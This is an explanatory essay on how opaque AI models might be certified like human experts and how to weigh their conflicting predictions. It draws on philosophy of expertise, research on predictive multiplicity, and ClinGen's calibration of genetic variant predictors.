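# Certifying opaque AI models as experts and deciding between them when they disagree

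## How people rely on experts they cannot check

Most people take their beliefs about technical matters from specialists whose work they cannot check. A patient accepts a cardiologist's reading of a scan, and a court accepts an engineer's account of why a bridge fell. This is reasonable because medical boards and universities certify specialists, specialists build up records of success and failure, and there are customary ways of handling their disagreements. Artificial intelligence (AI) models now make some of the same judgments, such as whether an X-ray shows disease or how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that their users, and often their makers, cannot follow how they get from input to prediction. Ross (2022) points out in *AI and the expert* that the engineers behind such a system may know what data it learned from but not what part each item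 played in a given prediction.

Models also contradict one another. In a fertility study published in 2026, *Endometrial immune dysregulation shapes CD8+ T cell mediated reproductive outcomes*, five models predicted whether pregnancy would succeed or fail for 110 patients whose embryos had repeatedly failed to implant. Their predictions all matched for 23 patients (20.9%) and conflicted for the other 87.

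A patient among those 87 has to decide what to believe without being able to examine any of the models. An agency that licenses medical software must decide in advance, for thousands of patients, which models a clinic may use and what the clinic should do when they conflict. For decades, philosophers have studied both problems as they arise with human experts.

### Hardwig on deference

The philosopher John Hardwig asked how a belief can be rational when the believer holds none of the evidence for it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gave examples from his own case, among them that smoking causes lung cancer. His solution moves the question back a step. Let A be an expert, B a layperson and p some claim. A has evidence for p and B has none, but B may have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig held that this can make B's belief rational, even under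 four conditions:

1. B has not carried out the inquiry that would supply the evidence for p.
2. B is not competent to carry it out, and perhaps could never become so.
3. B cannot assess the merits of the evidence that A's inquiry produced.
4. B may not even understand that evidence, or how it supports p.

The conditions describe how deep B's dependence can go. Hardwig required A's inquiry to have been "sustained, prolonged, and systematic". He deliberately left truth out of his definition of an expert, because often nobody can say whose view is true, but outsiders can usually tell who has inquired at length. Where long inquiry helps at all, A is less likely to be wrong than B.

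Anyone who denies that it can be rational to rely on experts one cannot check has to say that most beliefs in a complex society are irrational, and that people become less rational as their society learns more. This would apply to scientists as well as laypeople. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was produced.

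Critics have steadily objected to Hardwig's view that B's reasons, however good, are not evidence for p itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* attacks this "no-evidence thesis". The dispute matters in practice because, if an expert's word is evidence, one can try to measure how strong that evidence is. Asking how strong a model's word is as evidence is more useful than asking whether the model deserves deference.

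Opaque models create another problem for the argument. Hardwig accepted that a chain of trust can be long, as when B trusts a family doctor who trusts a cardiologist, but he insisted that it must end with someone who has the necessary evidence. In this case the cardiologist has read the scan and knows why the shadow matters. With an opaque model, the third and fourth conditions hold for everybody, including its makers. Either the model itself must count as the expert at the end of the chain, or the chain must end in a different kind of evidence, about how often the model is right. Ross, who proposes certifying models in the way human experts are certified, thinks the model can count as the expert.

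Hardwig accepted that laypeople can have grounds for refusing to defer to an expert, who may have a stake in the outcome, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument directly. He also conceded that laypeople have no method for deciding when experts are divided. They can follow the best experts if it is possible to rank them, but the best sometimes disagree too. Laypeople must then suspend belief or choose on an admittedly nonrational basis, which is little help to a patient who must decide about treatment.

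### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought Hardwig was too pessimistic. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have other reasons to trust one expert more than another. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) listed five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement by other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and past records.

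A novice usually cannot judge the technical premises of an argument but can watch how experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman was warier of quickness and smoothness, because good coaching also produces them. An opaque model has no argument of its own that anyone can inspect. At best it comes with an explanation added afterwards or, if it is a language model, with fluent prose and a confidence score, and these are close to the smoothness Goldman distrusted. Maximin Lange, whose team tests language models on medical cases, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a model would give the same numeric confidence for a patient outside its training as for a textbook case. A confidence score is useful only if the model is calibrated, so that, for example, events it gives a 70% chance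 happen about 70% of the time. Checking calibration requires comparing the scores with actual outcomes.

Agreement by other experts looks like the easiest evidence to use, since the novice need only count heads. Goldman showed with a short piece of probability theory why counting can mislead. His tool was the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis H is true than if it is false. Suppose expert X gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether H is true or false. X's endorsement of H then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which lifts a novice from even odds to 80% confidence. When a second expert Y also endorses H, the ratio becomes

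When two experts, X and Y, both endorse a hypothesis H, the strength of their combined endorsement as evidence for H is the ratio [P(X endorses | H) × P(Y endorses | X endorses, H)] / [P(X endorses | not H) × P(Y endorses | X endorses, not H)]. This compares how probable both endorsements are if H is true with how probable they are if H is false. If Y would endorse H whenever X does, whether or not H is true, Y's endorsement adds no evidence beyond X's.

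If Y is as good as X and errs independently, Y contributes another factor of 4, and the novice's confidence rises to about 94%. If Y repeats whatever X says, as a disciple repeats a guru, both of Y's terms equal 1 and the ratio stays at 4. Y also adds nothing if it sometimes departs from X but is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right. Opaque models can easily supply any amount of agreement, but its value as evidence depends entirely on that second factor, and so on whether the models make the same mistakes.

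Credentials summarize agreement among experts. In Goldman's account, established authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and know the facts they consider fundamental to the field. Examiners therefore assess how a candidate works as well as the answers. With an opaque model they have only the answers, usually summarized as a test score, and a good score on one task may be a poor predictor of performance on a related one. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, tested 21 language models on 29 standard patient cases. Medical Economics reported that the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had complete information, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an adequate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain the symptoms. Newer models may close that gap, but a certifier would still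 have to test each task separately, whereas an examiner of doctors can assume that certain skills come together.

On interests and biases, Goldman cited a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A model's seller also has a financial interest, so the same caution applies where the seller runs the tests and reports the scores. Bias can also enter through the data. Ross notes that a model may combine facts such as postcode and university into what amounts to a judgment by race, even after its makers have removed race from the data. A lawyer can ask an expert witness who is paying, but no similar question will reveal which factors an opaque model has used.

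That leaves experts' past records, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best source of evidence. He argued that a novice can judge some answers even in a field he does not understand, because a claim he cannot check at first may become easy to check later. Few people today can work out whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. If someone is repeatedly right about such things ahead of time, the novice can conclude that this person must have some special knowledge, without having it himself. Goldman added that experts who have proved themselves this way can then vouch for others, so a few good records support trust in many people.

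A model's track record is its past predictions compared with what happened. People can compile one without understanding the model, so with opaque models they have to rely on the record for much of what they would judge from a human expert's arguments and training. Goldman acknowledged that novices seldom have access to track records. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how two rival witnesses have done in the past.

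### What credentialing bodies do

Few patients investigate any of this themselves. They rely on bodies that do it for them by testing candidates, admitting those who pass, disciplining members who fall short and expelling the worst. Certification, in this sense, is a public statement by a recognised body that someone meets a standard for a stated task, and the body can withdraw it. Ross emphasises the withdrawal. Lawyers can be struck off and doctors can lose their licences, so that the public knows to stop relying on them.

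The bodies that credential human experts have two features that are hard to reproduce for models. Their members mostly come from the profession they oversee, so they can follow a colleague's reasoning and find faults in it. They have also had a long time to earn trust. Ross observes that the credentialing of human experts has proved trustworthy only through repeated success over the years, and that dealings with opaque AI have had "both a short and checkered past".

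Even a sound examination would not solve the fertility patient's problem, because all five models might pass it with similar marks.

### Why good models conflict

Models can conflict even when they are not opaque. Doctors have long used heart-risk scores whose formulas anyone can read, and *Navigating the Landscape of Cardiovascular Risk Scores* (2024) compared eight of them on the same Lithuanian patients. All eight gave the same risk category for only 1.49% of patients. One score rated 67.4% of the patients high-risk, while another rated 61% low-risk. Some of this conflict is easy to explain, because the scores were developed on different populations and do not all predict the same event. More surprisingly, models fitted to the same data, for the same outcome and with the same accuracy, can also conflict.

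Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual cases, because an accuracy figure gives the number of mistakes but not which cases they fall on. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to the existence of many equally good models and called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. He was concerned that such models explain the data differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020; first circulated in 2019) examines how individuals are affected. It defines predictive multiplicity as the existence of several models with about the same accuracy that give conflicting predictions for the same people, and it introduces measures that later researchers have built on.

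The smallest example has 100 people and two yes-or-no traits, with 25 people for each combination. The outcome occurs when a person has exactly one of the traits. A linear model, which adds up points for each trait and compares the total with a threshold, can get at most three of the four groups right. There are four ways to do this, each of which gets a different group wrong, so the four resulting models are all 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree on 50 people, and none of the 100 gets the same prediction from all four.

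To measure the effect in real data, Marx and colleagues start from the most accurate model of a given type, h₀, and consider every model of that type whose error rate is higher by no more than a small tolerance ε. They then compute two quantities:

- Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one of these models would reverse.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that a switch from h₀ to any single one of them would reverse.

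Discrepancy cannot exceed twice the error rate of h₀, plus ε. When there are only two possible answers and two models disagree, one of them must be wrong, so models that make few mistakes can disagree in only a few cases.

Their best-known result concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Marx and colleagues fitted their own linear models to predict rearrest, using 5,380 records from data that the news organisation ProPublica had published about COMPAS. They did not test the tool itself. Their best model was wrong for about a third of people. Among rival models with up to one percentage point more error, they found one that reversed the prediction for about 17% of people, whereas the limit just described would have permitted a discrepancy of about 66%. For 44% of people, at least one rival reversed the prediction, a share known as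 the ambiguity. Across eight datasets on reoffending and pretrial release, the ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. For violent reoffending in the COMPAS data, it was 72.9% among African Americans and 37.2% among white people.

These are worst cases, which the researchers found by using a computer to search for models whose predictions conflicted the most. When they instead fitted 1,100 models by varying the usual settings, as a developer might, discrepancy was 7% and ambiguity was 10%. A developer who tries a few alternatives and sees little conflict has therefore not ruled out greater conflict, but ordinary practice may seldom produce a model that conflicts as much as the worst case.

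The COMPAS models were simple enough to print on a page, but later work has found the same effect in opaque models, where the cause can be as slight as the random numbers that start the training. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) explains that a neural network's training can end at many different solutions, so two runs on the same dataset may produce models that often disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) tested this on medical images. For each combination of image type and network design, the study trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. All but two copies were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group. Yet the share of images on which the copies failed to agree ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound,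 and for those patients the diagnosis would depend on the random starting weights.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues extended the measures in 2023 from yes-or-no answers to probabilities. They found the widest spread near the cut-off for a decision, according to the summary in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026). *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) covers forecasts over time. On most of its datasets, at almost every point forecast, some pair of near-best models differed by more than half of the best model's average error. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, 2026) relates predictive multiplicity to the accuracy rules in the European Union's AI law. It proposes a conflict ratio for each individual, so that a provider could find the people about whom its candidate models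 disagree.

Some cases differ from COMPAS. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They used data on about 17,500 releases to build many new models of similar accuracy, which agreed with one another far more than in the theoretical worst case. Singh and Castillo had required every model to raise its risk estimate for adverse facts and lower it for progress in rehabilitation, which probably excluded many of the conflicting models that an unrestricted search would find. The severity of the problem therefore has to be measured for each task.

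Copies of a model disagree less when they are more accurate, as the limit on discrepancy would suggest. When Lockfisch and colleagues moved from a smaller to a larger network on breast ultrasound, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all copies of the network agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, and agreement barely changed. Nearly every copy gave the same wrong diagnosis for some images, and comparing the copies would not have flagged those errors.

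## Certifying AI models as experts and trusting their agreement

Copies of one network can make the same wrong diagnosis because they share almost everything, including their design, training images and labels. Ross proposes building models with much less in common and treating their agreement as a sign that they are right. This is part of a larger proposal to treat opaque models as society treats human experts. The proposal also covers when people may defer to a model and how a public body might certify it.

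### The case for accepting opacity

People already trust experts such as doctors with their lives, even when they cannot follow the experts' reasoning. Anyone who wants to ban opaque models from all serious uses therefore has to explain why models should have to meet a stricter standard of transparency than doctors.

Ross argues that trust in experts depends on their expertise and on the institutions that verify it. She accepts that comparing AI models to doctors would fail if trust depended on doctors being human and wanting their patients to do well. Patients trust a surgeon they have never met because they assume that nobody could hold the job without the necessary skill. On this view, people ask for transparency mainly because they want to know whether a model is trustworthy, and there may be other ways to find out. A diagnostic tool is trustworthy if it is accurate, if small changes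 in its input do not disrupt its output, and if its training data were broad and representative. Testers can check all of this without following the tool's reasoning, as long as they can see the data.

Ross argues that banning opaque models in medicine, climate science and food production could deprive people of large benefits, and that vulnerable people might lose the most.

### Three conditions for deference

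Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions into three that a proposed use of an opaque model must meet:

1. Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale at which the opaque model will do it.
2. Transparent models are not practically capable of doing it.
3. Nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time that the task allows.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis on AI and testimony, points out that a more literal translation of Hardwig, without the mention of scale, would require only that no person or transparent model had done the task. People could then defer to a machine on a trivial question simply because nobody had worked it out.

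The second condition probably excludes the most models. Ross quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that she had not yet come across a high-stakes decision that required a black box. Ross thinks there may be some, especially where speed matters. *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (Peters 2024) cites Rudin's finding that simple models often match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts. Models that predict reoffending use such data, so an opaque one would probably fail the condition, while some models that analyse medical images might meet it. Ross expects her framework to rule out many of the most criticised systems already in use.

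The third condition requires a real inability to explain the model, so a company that has not spent the money to try does not qualify.

A model could meet all three conditions and still be worthless. Its predictions may be no better than guesses even if nobody has done its task at scale, no transparent model can do it, and nobody can explain how the model works. The conditions show that people would have to depend on an opaque model to get the task done at all, but not that they should depend on this one. Ross also requires that the benefits of success outweigh both the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the task undone, and she wants people to stay involved to make value judgments and watch for bias. But nobody can compare the benefits with the harms without knowing how often the model is right, so the decision to rely on it depends mostly on certification.

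### Certification without a history

Ross sees the beginnings of a credentialing process in the work of standards organisations such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, but leaves open what form a successful process would take. The harder problem is that nobody yet knows which certification methods work. To earn the trust that medical boards have, a certifier would need a record showing that the models it passed did better in use than those it failed. Ross admits that any substitute for this missing record would be "highly speculative".

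Ross tentatively suggests measuring history in epochs. An epoch is one complete pass through the training data, during which the training program compares the network's outputs with the known answers and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. Training usually takes many epochs. Deep learning models may have been around for only about ten years when Ross wrote, but they had gone through a massive number of epochs, which she suggests might count as a long time on an AI timescale.

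The suggestion fails because an epoch adds no new outcomes. Suppose a network trains on the records of 1,000 patients for 50 epochs. It processes 50,000 examples, but these describe only 1,000 patients, and the training program was given the answers from the start. A doctor who reads the same 1,000 case files 50 times has studied hard but has not treated anyone. Extra epochs can even make a network worse on new cases, because it may begin to memorise its training cases. Ross herself notes that choosing the number of epochs is considered something of an art.

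A profession's history is informative partly because doctors meet new diseases and different patients over the years, and the public finds out which medical schools had low standards. Epochs also lack this kind of evidence, because they are repeated passes through a fixed dataset.

Test data that the model has not seen are a better substitute. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, grants that a model doing well on a large set of such data has an excellent track record in one sense. Each test case is a prediction that can be checked against an answer the model did not have. But the test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, and Duede gives two reasons why success on them may not carry over to actual use. First, rare events can be so varied that even a large test set includes few of them. Second, training can produce many models with equally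 good test scores that behave very differently in use. Because the models are opaque, developers have trouble telling which to discard.

### What a majority is worth

When a few experts dissent from a significant majority, Ross's rule is to follow the majority. To apply this rule to AI, she proposes that developers build several opaque models with different architectures (internal network designs) and train them on different but relevant data. If the models still agree, she thinks there may be no better evidence that they are trustworthy. She is unsure whether enough sufficiently different models exist for any given task, but argues that building them may be well worth the cost.

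Goldman's likelihood ratios show how much the weight of a majority depends on the differences between the models. Suppose five models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 4, and each vote against divides them by 4. A four-to-one majority therefore gives odds of 4⁴/4 = 64 to 1, or about 98% confidence. A three-to-two majority gives 4³/4² = 4 to 1, or 80%, which is no better than asking a single model. Ross is therefore right to ask for a significant majority rather than a bare one.

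Now suppose the four models in the majority are copies that always give the same answer. They count as one model, so the dissenter cancels them out and the odds return to even. The same four-to-one vote can therefore justify 98% confidence or only 50%, depending on how the models are related, and a user who sees only the votes cannot tell which.

Independence also makes disagreement more common. Five independent models that are each 80% accurate would be unanimous in 32.8% of cases and split four to one in another 41.6%. They would split three to two in the remaining 25.6%, where Ross's rule would give no clear guidance. Five copies of one model would always agree, but their agreement would be no more evidence than a single model's output. The five models conflicted for 87 of the 110 fertility patients, a higher rate than in either example.

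Another drawback of giving the models different training data is that they may disagree because each fits its own group, such as young or old patients. Their votes should then not count equally, because one model is more relevant to the patient. Someone has to decide which data are "appropriately relevant", as Ross requires, before the count is informative.

Even a large majority of independent experts can be wrong for a long time. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives the example of stomach ulcers, which most researchers blamed on excess acid. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on the bacterial explanation nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued, and by 1984 there was decisive evidence that they were right. Singer and Garzino Demo want AI systems to work in diverse groups, partly because diversity delays agreement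 and keeps unpopular answers under consideration. A patient who must decide this month does better to follow the majority, while a research field that can wait has reason to keep investigating the minority's answer.

### Whether a model can be an expert

Ross's comparison assumes that relying on a model can be justified in the same way as relying on an expert. Duede disagrees. He thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the method of training neural networks with many layers, but that the justification must be of a new kind because neither of the familiar kinds fits.

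Scientists rely on some instruments because those instruments are physically linked to what they measure. Radiation causes an electric charge in a Geiger counter, and mercury expands when heated. Such a link can make an instrument reliable even when nobody understands how it works, which is why Galileo could use and improve telescopes without a full theory of optics. A neural network has no such link to its subject, because its output is a mathematical function of whatever data someone enters. Computer simulations are also mathematical, but their builders can state the principles behind them and when those principles apply, which nobody can do for a trained neural network.

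Duede argues that the comparison with experts fails because, as Hardwig held, a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. A mathematician's reputation gives a physicist reason to accept a theorem only because there is a proof that someone can check. Even if a neural network has something like reasons for its outputs, nobody can inspect them. Some techniques estimate how the output would change if the input changed slightly, but scientists assess a colleague by reading the colleague's argument, without having to guess at it from answers to slightly different questions.

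This is a strong objection to treating a model's certificate as equivalent to a doctor's. It is a weaker objection to certification itself, because a certifier could offer the narrower assurance that the model has been right at a given rate on a given kind of case. Duede mainly warns that this assurance may not extend beyond those cases. His own positive account is still a sketch. He places his hopes in methods that study a model by observation and experiment, as scientists study natural systems, and he concedes that these methods are not yet robust.

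Duede's view implies that when two models with similar test scores disagree, the scores cannot show which one to trust. Investigators would have to experiment on both models to learn where each one fails, and then work out which is more likely to fail on the case at hand. A patient could not do this, though a laboratory might be able to.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate they are. It draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the intellectual abilities of the person who has it. But a patient deciding which prediction to believe doesn't need to settle whether a model is an expert, as long as there is good evidence of how often it is right.

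### Trust in people and reliance on machines

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises a different problem, that of responsibility. Many philosophers hold that scientists must trust one another because no member of a large team can check everyone else's work. Trust here means more than reliance. Someone who relies on a rope may be disappointed when it breaks, but only a person can betray trust, because only a person can answer for their actions.

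Ordinary instruments fit this picture. A biologist who does not understand a microscope can trust the engineers who designed it, because they understand it and can take responsibility for it. A model breaks this chain of trust if it is what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called essentially opaque, meaning that human limits prevent anyone from knowing everything that matters about how it works. Koskinen concludes that nobody can then take full, informed responsibility for the model. Scientists depend on it much as they would on a colleague, but unlike a colleague, it cannot take responsibility for its mistakes.

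Koskinen illustrates the danger with a small printed patch that researchers designed in 2018. When the patch was in a scene, image classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, whatever else it showed. Even the researchers were not entirely sure why it worked. Anyone would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but a subtler mistake of the same kind could go unnoticed.

Peters replied that Koskinen's standard for responsibility is too demanding. Parents are commonly liable for damage done by their three-year-old, even though they do not understand the child's brain. Scientists do not fully understand their own thinking either, yet they are responsible for their conclusions. Peters argues that developers can take responsibility for a model if they can design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably, and that independent auditors can check whether they have done so. In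 a second reply, *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), he again agreed that science requires trust between people but denied that such trust requires full transparency.

The example of the child supports only part of this conclusion. A parent who pays for a broken window takes responsibility for the damage, but this gives no one a reason to believe what the child says. Similarly, a developer's promise to compensate patients would not make a diagnosis more likely to be right. The more useful part of Peters's reply is the requirement that the model be reliable and that outsiders check it.

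Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, bases an answer to Koskinen on that requirement. The counterexample is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 it far outperformed about 100 rival methods in a contest whose organisers compared predictions with laboratory measurements that the entrants had not seen. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on such a model even if no one understands everything it learned. They need convincing empirical evidence that it is reliable in the relevant context, gathered properly by trustworthy researchers.

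Ortmann's reply keeps the most persuasive part of Koskinen's view, because the people who tested the model are still accountable for it. They need to understand only the test. This is also the best defence of Ross's proposal, since a certifying body could employ such testers and take responsibility for their work.

However, AlphaFold2 is an unusually favourable case, because laboratories can measure protein shapes well enough to test its predictions. Even so, the tests cover only a sample. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) still counts AlphaFold's untested predictions as scientific knowledge, and so gives up the idea that such knowledge can never be deeply opaque. To rely on a prediction for an untested protein, scientists have to assume that the protein is similar enough to the tested ones. A certifier would have to make the same assumption about each new patient.

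On Koskinen's view, scientists faced with conflicting models would have to return to evidence that people can examine, because nobody can give a full account of either model's prediction. Koskinen does not object to using opaque models to suggest hypotheses that scientists then test by other means, so a laboratory could treat the conflicting predictions as two hypotheses and test them by experiment. A fertility patient cannot test the predictions before choosing, because the only experiment is the treatment itself. On Ortmann's view, the patient should prefer the model that competent testers have shown to be more reliable for similar patients. If the testers have found both equally reliable, his argument gives no reason to choose one over the other.

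### Treating an AI as a witness

Most philosophers define testimony so that the speaker must intend to communicate something, and current AI models probably have no intentions. Rico Hauswald's definition of authority avoids this difficulty. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), he holds that AI can be an epistemic authority in a functional sense, because people relate to it much as they relate to human authorities. Bell reports that Hauswald counts a source as an authority if its outputs indicate the truth strongly enough that a person should believe them, and objects that the rings of a tree would then be an authority on its age.

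Bell prefers to leave the definitions alone and reason about an AI as if it were a human witness. The method comes from the philosopher Mary Hesse's theory of analogies in science. A conclusion about human witnesses carries over to AI if three things hold: the two share certain observable features, those features make the conclusion true of humans, and no known difference between humans and AI would break the connection. For instance, a surgeon's long record of success is a reason to rely on the surgeon because it shows how often the surgeon succeeds. A model's record shows the same thing about the model, so the reason carries over.

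Bell applies the method to what Hauswald calls the "subject/2-AI" problem, in which a layperson must choose between two AI systems in an unfamiliar field. Bell thinks Goldman's advice about human experts mostly carries over, including the advice to look for a consensus, compare track records and watch for bias. The advice about track records does carry over well. The advice about bias needs some adapting, since a model has no financial interests of its own but may have learned from data that left out certain groups.

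Two models trained on the same data may agree because they learned the same error, which makes consensus a harder case than Bell allows. Bell lists training data among the features of AI that have no human counterpart, but holds that none of these features affects how well a system can fill the role of an expert. Human experts can also share teachers and textbooks, but they cannot be copied exactly, as models can. Under Bell's third requirement, advice to trust a consensus of human experts should apply to AI models only when there is evidence that the models do not share their mistakes.

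### An AI's output as one reason among others

A user who has found a reliable model must still decide how much weight to give it. One view, which philosophers call preemptionism, is that the user should replace their own reasons with the model's verdict. The argument is that if a model is right more often than a doctor, a doctor who sometimes overrules it will tend to be right less often than one who always follows it.

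In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that users should instead add an AI's output to their own reasons. A reliable model can still miss something the doctor knows, and its general success may lead the doctor to assume that it accounts for everything. It also shows none of the hesitation or faulty argument that might reveal a human expert's mistake. Doctors who always defer may gradually lose the skill to notice when the model is wrong. A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, cited in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, gives this concern some support. People who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

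Lange's practical rule is to defer to an AI that qualifies as an authority unless one of four things is true:

- The question lies outside the area in which testers have validated the AI.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

In ordinary cases this rule is closer to preemptionism than Lange's general statement suggests, because a user who finds none of these exceptions simply defers. Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities, though he thinks some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

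Under the third exception, the user should withhold or reconsider deference when two comparably reliable models disagree. A doctor can then rely on examining the patient and perhaps order another test. A patient with no medical knowledge has little else to rely on, and faces the problem Goldman studied, in which a novice must choose between rival experts.

The exception could also apply far too often. Marx and colleagues found that for 44% of people in the COMPAS data, at least one of many nearly equally accurate models reversed the prediction, though not always the same model. If every model that someone could build counted as a comparably reliable authority, users could almost never be sure that deference was justified. Counting only models that a recognised body has certified for the task would be more workable. But each additional certified model would create more chances for disagreement,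 and so more cases in which users should not simply defer. Certifying only one model per task would avoid these conflicts, but users would lose the warning that disagreement from a second model might have provided.

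## Choosing one tested model in advance

Clinical genetics has adopted a less drastic rule than certifying only one model per task. ClinGen, an American consortium that sets standards for interpreting genetic tests, checks many models and publishes how much weight their scores deserve. A laboratory may use any of these models, but it should choose one before it sees any scores.

The rule treats a model as an instrument, like a thermometer checked against known temperatures. A neural network lacks the physical link that Duede saw in thermometers, but ClinGen's method does not need one because it relies on counting how many variants with a given score are known to be harmful.

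These models predict whether a DNA variant, a difference from the usual genetic sequence, causes disease. Most deal with missense variants, which replace one amino acid (a building block of proteins) with another. Everyone carries thousands of these, and most are harmless. About 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar, a public database where laboratories share their classifications, are still of uncertain significance (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026, *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*). Doctors cannot base treatment on an uncertain variant. For many variants a computer prediction is the only evidence, so the weight given to it matters.

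### The rule that predictors must agree

In 2015 two American professional bodies, one for medical genetics and one for molecular pathology, published guidelines for classifying genetic variants. The guidelines list several kinds of evidence, such as whether a variant accompanies a disease in families and how common it is in the population. A laboratory could count computer predictions only as "supporting" evidence, the lowest grade, and had to ignore them all unless every program it had tried agreed.

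Requiring programs to agree improves accuracy. Álvarez de la Campa, Padilla and de la Cruz (2017), in *Development of pathogenicity predictors specific for variants that do not comply with clinical guidelines*, tested five programs on 59,442 variants in 228 proteins. They scored accuracy on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. PolyPhen-2 scored 0.57 on its own, but 0.70 on the variants where another program, SIFT, gave the same answer.

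The drawback was that any two programs disagreed on 10% to 35% of variants, depending on the pair, and the figure reached about 45% across all combinations of two to five programs. The guidelines required laboratories to discard the predictions for these variants, so a laboratory that added programs to be safer would also have to discard more predictions. The discarded predictions still contained some information. When Álvarez de la Campa and colleagues trained small neural networks on the disputed variants alone, nearly all did better than chance, though not well enough for clinical use.

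The guidelines did not specify which programs to use, or how many. A laboratory could count the result as evidence if it ran two programs that agreed, but not if it also ran a third that disagreed. Many of the programs also use overlapping methods, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, for the reason Goldman gave about experts who repeat one another.

### From scores to graded evidence

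ClinGen's alternative was to measure how much each program's score is worth. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, calibrated 13 tools, using the same steps for each:

1. They collected variants that laboratories had already classified as harmful or harmless in ClinVar by December 2019. These classifications served as the reference standard, meaning the accepted answers against which to score predictions. The researchers removed common variants, uncertain or disputed ones, and those they knew developers had used to train the tools. This left 11,834 variants in 1,914 genes.
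2. They estimated that 4.41% of the rare missense variants that people carry in disease-related genes are harmful. They could not read this figure off ClinVar, because its mix of harmful and harmless variants differs from the population's.
3. For each score, they took a window of similar scores, normally wide enough to include at least 100 classified variants. They counted the harmful and harmless variants in the window, giving the harmless ones extra weight to match the 4.41% figure. The resulting share of harmful variants is the local posterior probability, or the chance that a variant with roughly this score is harmful.
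4. They compared this probability with fixed thresholds for four grades of evidence. To allow for chance, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data and used the cautious end of the range. A score earned a grade only if every more extreme score also earned it.

The weighting in the third step makes a large difference. Suppose a calibration set contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless variants, and one window has 60 harmful and 40 harmless. A score in that window has a likelihood ratio of 60/40 = 1.5, which raises the probability of harm only from 4.41% to about 6.5%, too little to count as evidence. If the window had 90 harmful variants and 10 harmless ones, the ratio would be 9 and the probability about 29%, enough for the second grade.

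The thresholds below are for evidence of harm. The last column gives the matching scores for one of the 13 tools, REVEL, on its scale of 0 to 1.

| Grade | Minimum likelihood ratio | Minimum probability of harm | REVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.41 | 10.0% | 0.644 to 0.773 |
| Moderate | 5.79 | 21.1% | 0.773 to 0.932 |
| Strong | 33.5 | 60.7% | 0.932 or higher |
| Very strong | 1,124 | 98.1% | none |

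Each ratio is the square of the one above it, so two supporting pieces of evidence are worth one moderate piece, and two moderate pieces are worth one strong piece. This holds only if the pieces are independent. Pejaver and colleagues therefore limit how much evidence a laboratory may add for a variant's position in an important part of the protein, since the tools' scores may already reflect it. Evidence that a variant is harmless has a matching scale. A REVEL score between 0.290 and 0.644 does not count as evidence either way.

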